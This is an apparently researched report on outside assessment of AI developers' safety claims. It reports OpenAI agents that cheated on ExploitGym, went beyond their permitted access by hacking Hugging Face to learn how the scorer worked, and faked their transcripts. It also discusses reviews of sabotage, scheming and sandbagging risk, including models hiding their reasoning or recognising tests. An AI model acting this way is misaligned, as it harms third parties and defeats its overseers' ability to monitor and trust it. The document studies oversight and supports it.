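The third case was an investigation of a past incident. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied them with software. Over several days, a large group of agents hacked into Hugging Face.

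OpenAI let in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they expected to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 distinct transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

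The extra material corrected a misunderstanding. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of some large project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks.

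The agents were mostly trying to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. However, they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly, though OpenAI had set up no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

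That mistaken belief also gave the agents a reason to falsify their records. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what they had done. All the fakes the investigators saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

An ordinary pre-release test would have revealed very little of this. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour also depended on hundreds of agents working together. Some deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group, which testing one agent at a time would not show.

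The investigators could not experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for datasets and rely on OpenAI to assemble them. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

They also could not read most of what they had. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if the average was only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all. So the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers had run on. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed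 for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have detected any.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this reliance on AI as a reason to think the study incomplete. The study was incomplete, but some parts are more reliable than others. The number of agents and the timing of the attack come from matching two large sets of records, so a few errors by the AI readers wouldn't change them much. The account of what the agents were thinking calls for more caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised many of the examples.

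The agreed scope was a more serious restriction. OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether the planned repairs would help, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many obeyed requests from strangers on a message board. An embedded investigator can get a lead like that by asking, but these investigators had no mandate to follow it up.

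METR had described a much fuller inquiry the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this inquiry would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI showed a good deal about what the agents did but hardly anything about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

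OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, and OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in public. According to the published version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

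### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised employee-like access too, but the two companies then agreed to rather different arrangements.

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact what they write. The third tier has similar publication rights and adds access like an employee's. So far METR is the only organisation in it. (Anthropic also works with Faculty, part of the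 consultancy Accenture.)

The first tier offers the public little that is new, since its publication rule resembles the one METR accepted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The third tier is a real change. The six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space, and the company withholds only customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when justified. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see this team's work.

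OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that six people from Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. They will spend four months on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

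1. Training did not encourage models to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them into it.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Outsiders have mostly had to take claims like these on trust, and only the second is a matter for ordinary model testing.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, sets out the terms. The table compares them with Apollo's terms and with METR's at Anthropic.

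| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Code, training data, training records and saved versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | None under METR's standard policy, which allows free computing credits | OpenAI's stated practice in 2025 was to offer payment that does not depend on the result | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
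| Staff approval | Anthropic chose METR; employees may share information with the team as with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce employee |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
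| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; special rule for what employees say | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Escalation | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions | To OpenAI's executives, then its Safety and Security Committee |

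METR will also work at OpenAI, on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can decide for itself what to look for within that run. A second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitors notice bad behaviour, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the parties were still discussing its scope.

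Apollo cannot publish a claim solely on an employee's word. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for two weeks, either OpenAI would have to formally attest to it or Apollo would have to establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is sensible in that employees can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't print rumours. It works tolerably well for facts that records can confirm. But the most useful thing an employee can offer is often a judgement that no log will confirm, such as that nobody on the team trusts a certain safeguard. OpenAI would then decide whether the public hears about it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI also chooses which employees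 Apollo can speak to, which gives it a second way to keep an awkward opinion out of the report.

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models could hide even more. Its staff will test at least one such model, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, but the public version can cover only released models. Under this rule, the Hugging Face investigators could not have published their results about the model behind 95% of the agents. The public report will therefore leave out the models that probably get the least outside scrutiny.

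### Is Goodfire a third-party assessor?

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

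Mowshowitz seems right about most of it. A firm that helps debug a model during training is helping to make it, so it is not a third party in that work. If Goodfire later reported that the model was well behaved, it would partly be assessing its own work. The arrangement could still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than an outside report would. Goodfire may also publish some findings about models it did not help change, and those would count as third-party evidence. But the project as a whole is not a check on OpenAI in the way Apollo's is.

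### Promises, dismissals and trade secrets

Altman had promised employee-like access, and the November agreements don't provide it. The plainest evidence comes from one of the assessors. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that OpenAI will decide on any request for more. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams, picks the staff they can speak to and offers each assessor different terms. It also points to OpenAI's own footnote, which concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest on published terms that anyone can check.)

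Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily let in four capable organisations, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and links them to a different commitment, the White House accord on superintelligence. OpenAI agreed under that accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and the agreements may well satisfy it. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader access, and Transluce expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

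In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement, saying that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but Krell answers that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The Hugging Face investigation supports his worry, since three capable people could not read the records of a single incident. Six people who stay for a long time can at least choose what to examine and come back to it, but they may not have looked everywhere.

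Embedded assessors also learn less when employees are afraid to speak to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

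The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could describe the same conduct, because an employee who tells an evaluator something confidential may be breaking company rules. Whichever account is right, employees will say less if they believe they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders, and an embedded assessor will find it hard to tell a team with no concerns from one that is keeping quiet. One of METR's October proposals, that developers allow private interviews with staff, would partly address this. OpenAI could also state in writing what its employees may tell an assessor.

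The companies have reasons for caution. Information about how a company trains its models can be both a valuable secret and essential for judging risk, so disputes about redaction are hard to avoid. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in its talks. The companies also worry that assessors will take what they learn to a rival, and an assessor working in the office may overhear things unrelated to the assessment.

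Security is another concern, since attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models; in the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

A developer might also fear having to hand over an assessor's notes in a lawsuit, because a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI has particular reason to consider this, since California sued it over loss-of-control incidents in the same week that it announced the four agreements.

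These reasons support some of the restrictions much better than others. Working inside the company removes much of the security problem, because assessors can use the developer's machines and leave them in the building, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The fear of leaks to rivals can justify redactions, background checks and a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. They add that a developer's own employees may be free to move straight to a rival, so an assessor bound by strict rules could pose less risk.

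None of this gives OpenAI a strong reason to choose whom the assessors interview. Employees OpenAI did not choose are no more likely to reveal its trade secrets than employees it chose, and it can redact the report either way.

### How the agreements compare with the September recommendations

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations in September 2026, before any of these agreements. They ask developers to start hosting embedded assessments immediately, with at least the following:

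- The assessment covers three subjects: the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models.
- Assessors have access equal to that of comparable staff. They receive further information on request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.
- They stay continuously, and investigate serious incidents or major changes as these occur.
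- They keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and have legal protection for work within the agreed scope.
- They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer can redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, and the assessors state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.
- The developer publishes its response, and a named senior employee is accountable for it. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body.

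Anthropic's agreement with METR nearly meets the recommendation on access, falling short in its three exclusions. It meets the recommendation on redaction, and the ongoing access Amodei has promised would meet the one on continuity. It is not yet known whether METR will report every quarter, or whether Anthropic will respond publicly with a plan and a timetable.

OpenAI's agreements meet fewer of the recommendations. They provide for fixed visits, four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, and Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews only until continuous assessment is feasible. Between visits, a company can replace its models and rewrite its monitors. If the developer also decides whether and when the next visit happens, it can invite assessors when it expects favorable findings.

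The four projects cover alignment and at least some monitoring, but none has the controls on internal agents as its main topic, which is strange after an incident in which agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them. Apollo's terms follow the recommendation that a developer should not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of any non-public information, which is a broad category. Transluce does have a good escalation route, because it can take a dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

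Charnock and colleagues recommend legal protections mainly for assessors, so that they can report serious dangers without retaliation. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that employees who talk to assessors need protection at least as much.

Continuous assessment would also need far more people than now do this work. METR took part in all three early cases and has agreements with both companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money may not be its main constraint. But few people have the skills, and several companies would each need a team. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have to move staff from testing models before release, where some teams already have only a few days per model.

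## Evidence analysts who review the developer's own case

The best-documented case of evidence analysis dates from October 2025, when Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. Bowman and colleagues describe the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy, and conclude that the risk is very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

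### How METR took the report apart

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers first listed what Anthropic claimed. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine "risk pathways", or ways in which this could begin:

1. The model does safety research slightly badly across many projects.
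2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It plants weaknesses in code that a future misaligned model could use.
4. It corrupts the training data of future models.
5. It leaks information in order to damage Anthropic.
6. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
7. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
8. It sabotages research at other large AI developers.
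9. It sabotages decisions in major governments.

Anthropic also made three general claims that count against all nine. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

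A reviewer then has to work out which of these claims the conclusion depends on. METR complained that Anthropic had made this harder than necessary by not explaining which evidence mattered most, so a reader couldn't tell what finding would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had also cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into following malicious instructions as a sign of its limited competence, but METR thought this was barely relevant to whether the model could carry out a complex task.

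METR also asked for what was missing. Anthropic had already supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence behind a previous decision about the model's capabilities. METR wanted more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it
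- how much the computing power behind the models had grown from one to the next
- how far training might have affected the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

Anthropic answered all five and also let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4.

Finally, METR graded each claim in three ways. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily have filled. *Analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim as confidently as Anthropic stated it. METR graded each of these two as sufficient, non-critical or critical. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. *Agreement* is METR's own opinion of the claim, which can draw on evidence from outside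 the report.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Mostly agree |
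| It contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |

METR grades agreement separately because a claim can be true even if its author argues for it badly. For example, Anthropic had not explained how it worked out how hard it would be to sabotage particular safety projects or corrupt training data. METR recorded this as a significant gap, since current models might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions. METR still agreed that both pathways contributed little risk.

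### Ten assumptions and four tests for redactions

A reviewer sometimes needs to know that something did *not* happen, and a report may leave this out. So METR listed ten assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation.

Several of METR's questions to Anthropic concerned training. For example, METR asked it to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and that it had never seen the model underperform on purpose. Other questions concerned the model's written reasoning, such as whether training had penalised it for mentioning deception. The rest were about whether METR had seen the raw reasoning rather than a summary, whether METR could get performance out of the model close to the best that Anthropic had seen, and whether Anthropic knew anything else that a researcher would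 consider essential.

METR tried to make false answers risky. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had done only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. One interview can't verify ten assumptions about a company with many teams, though the prospect of more interviews may have made Anthropic answer more carefully. The checklist's questions are public, but METR could not publish the answers.

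Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed from the report. METR applied four tests:

- *Scope.* What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- *Justification.* Do the reasons it gave publicly fit the material?
- *Balance.* Do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency?
- *Materiality.* Does any removed passage matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

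The redactions were fairly small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR agreed that the redactions protected against misuse or kept commercial secrets, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The marks let readers see which paragraphs had text removed.

Materiality is the most useful of the four tests for someone who can't see the missing text. METR found that only two redacted matters affected its assessment: the estimated growth in computing power, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. The size of the growth mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 being similar enough to earlier models for experience with them to be a guide. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic shared the estimate. METR could not directly verify it, so members of the public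 who relied on METR's assessment were also trusting Anthropic on this point.

### Could Opus 4 hide its reasoning?

METR disagreed most with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had monitored some of the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and argued that a deceptive motive would have left signs there. To avoid leaving any, the model would have had to plan its concealment without writing any of the plan down, which seemed beyond a model that made mistakes on long tasks.

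METR objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex a "complex" task was, and suggested defining complexity by task length. This minor issue led to a significant one, which is that keeping quiet about a motive might not be a complex task. A model could have a habit of not verbalizing such thoughts, perhaps because training had rewarded the habit. Its reasoning would then look innocent even though it had never planned to conceal anything.

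The checklist covered whether training could have taught such a habit. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its own staff, so the first answer was apparently an honest mistake.

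The doubt also affected the claim that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, because that claim relied heavily on alignment tests. If the model could recognise a test without writing that it had done so, its good behaviour in the tests would be weaker evidence. METR described how training could have led to this. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught, which may have taught the model to cheat less, or to be more careful not to reveal its cheating. METR thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule out the second possibility.

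METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough. A model with hidden bad motives does little damage if it can't reliably carry out a long plan. METR thought that a very expensive set-up, such as taking a vote among a thousand attempts, might get Opus 4 to do hour-long programming tasks reliably. But such a set-up would be impractical for sabotage, and the model would probably still be far less capable than sabotage requires. METR also considered hidden misalignment unlikely, given its experience with earlier models.

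This seems a sound reason to accept the conclusion, but it will not last, because each more capable model weakens it. It also depends partly on the dispute about honesty, because a model that wanted to avoid attention could pretend to be less capable than it is. Anthropic replied that this would be a poor strategy, since a model that seems unreliable gets less important work and fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, because a patient model might prefer to wait.

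### From twenty-three issues to twelve

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the issues in the published report and others in conversation or in writing. Some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original 23.

That could mean the review worked and the developer fixed weak arguments before publishing them. It could also mean the developer persuaded the reviewer to drop its objections. A reader who has only the final version can't tell which issues Anthropic fixed in the report and which it answered privately, or whether the private answers were sound. METR largely solved this problem by changing its practice in 2026.

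### METR's reviews in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on 11 February. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR published a second review under the same title (2026), covering the 3 March version. Both reviews list the objections that METR dropped between the first review and the second, and mark most of those that it withdrew or downgraded because of private information. In its summary, METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

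The first review lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues, and the second lists 6 significant and 9 minor ones. One significant issue missing from the second review was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce it. After the revision, METR kept its two major objections but moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

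The first was about the alignment tests. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from them. METR had mostly agreed with a similar claim about Opus 4, but now it was "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of low-level misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed something worse. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

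METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could *not* do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR recommended tests that would establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and suggested that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of internal use of its coding tool instead of 10%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

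The private correspondence sometimes made METR more confident and sometimes less. An automated scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic explained that people had done a basic check of the missing tasks, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that a worrying result on the model's ability to carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed came from a test with methodological faults and was probably too high. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried about undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

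METR was most critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In about five pages, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems taking over research and development was very low. METR did not think the section adequately supported that conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with it based on the report's evidence alone.

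The main evidence was the same survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and another who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen "unlikely", so the survey could not establish that the chance was very low, however many people gave that answer.

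METR also found problems with the survey's wording and follow-up. Employees could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous threshold, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had discussed the same survey in its March reviews and had believed then that all five changed their answers, so it was worth asking about the survey again.

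METR also argued that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out the danger. AI systems that did all the experiments and engineering could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a risky field of science. That was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but a reviewer can't use evidence from public use to assess a model that is unreleased or used only internally. In both of its 2026 assessments, METR needed some evidence that would not have existed before launch.

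### SecureBio and the biological sections

METR did not review the two sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that it lacks expertise in those fields. SecureBio has such expertise, and its pilot review of part of an Anthropic risk report extends evidence analysis to biology. A biology reviewer can do much the same job as METR if it sees the non-public data behind the developer's conclusion and gets answers to its follow-up questions.

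SecureBio's rules for its assessments resemble METR's tests for redactions. A developer can mark confidential business information for removal but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also promises to publish corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. However, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This gives Anthropic much broader control than a right to redact secrets would, and SecureBio's own rules can't remove it.

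### Two reviews of narrower arguments

A reviewer can also examine a single argument rather than a full risk report covering many dangers. OpenAI found that some of the AI graders that scored its models' work during training had also seen the models' private reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), a mistake similar to the one Anthropic had made. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had not made the reasoning much less useful for monitoring. It shared a draft of its findings with outsiders, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

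OpenAI mainly argued that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well the models' reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that the investigation removed 80% of the extra worry Redwood would otherwise have had about the affected models.

The other 20% came from effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of the training episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of these episodes and the grader gave it a lower score each time, the model might learn not to mention the goal while still having it, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change. Redwood thought there was about a 3% chance that training had suppressed evidence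 of this general kind.

These episodes would make up about 15 in every million. Redwood's post gives a share ten times as large because of a multiplication error, which overstates the pressure in its example. Whether so few episodes could matter depends on how much training OpenAI did in total, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI ran several experiments in which training of this kind was not enough to change various properties of the reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, but wanted similar experiments on rare mentions of bad motives.

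Redwood also described three ways to treat evidence that a developer has but doesn't share. A reviewer can assume it supports the developer, ignore it, or assume the developer is showing only what helps its case. OpenAI's argument looked very reasonable under the first approach and somewhat weaker under the second, which is close to the one Redwood took. Under the third, Redwood found it "absolutely not convincing". Other reviewers should state which approach they take, because the same document can pass under one and fail under another.

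How much a mistake like this matters also depends on the argument it affects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic but concedes that the company's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning. The same training error would do far more damage to a report that relied on it heavily.

The review of Google DeepMind's argument started with much less contact with the developer. DeepMind had published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a scheming model would need to be able to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and have a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind used tests to argue that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

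*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review that took a team of six about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method from other safety-critical industries, to search the argument for "defeaters", which are doubts that could overturn a step in it.

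The team praised the case for being unusually explicit, but found that it left basic terms unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. Nor could the team tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research.

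A more serious problem was the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind needed this premise to argue that an AI model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm. It said the premise was supported by "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 an erroneous software change cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

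The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. But both cases were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. Someone who wants a harmful change to pass as a mistake still has to conceal the intention, though that may take much less skill than DeepMind assumed. The CrowdStrike case weakens the claim that sabotage requires the stealth of the most skilled humans, but it doesn't show that sabotage requires no stealth.

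The two reviews found different kinds of fault, partly because the reviewers had different amounts of contact with the developers. Redwood could discuss the draft with OpenAI's staff, who added answers to its most important questions, and it finished in about a week. The remaining dispute was about the size of an effect. Barrett and colleagues often could not tell whether DeepMind had not done an analysis or had done it without publishing it. But they questioned the boundaries of the argument more than METR did with Anthropic's nine pathways. They drew up their own list of ways a model could cause harm, including ordinary unreliability and staff coming to rely on AI too much. They recommend that every reviewer do this before comparing notes with the developer.

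### When the developer's answers are wrong

When METR published the 2025 review, it acknowledged its method's main limit, which was that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. It did not think its practices would withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A company could give a false answer about training that none of the reviewer's documents contradict. METR expected verification to become more important over time.

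Even a developer acting in good faith can't tell analysts what it doesn't know. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem.

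Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open, and the report did not consider the platforms. After searching the conversations, Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. A reviewer who checked every step of the February argument could have found it valid and still been wrong about the filters. Asking Anthropic to list all the traffic that bypassed the filters might have helped, but only if someone at the company had then checked.

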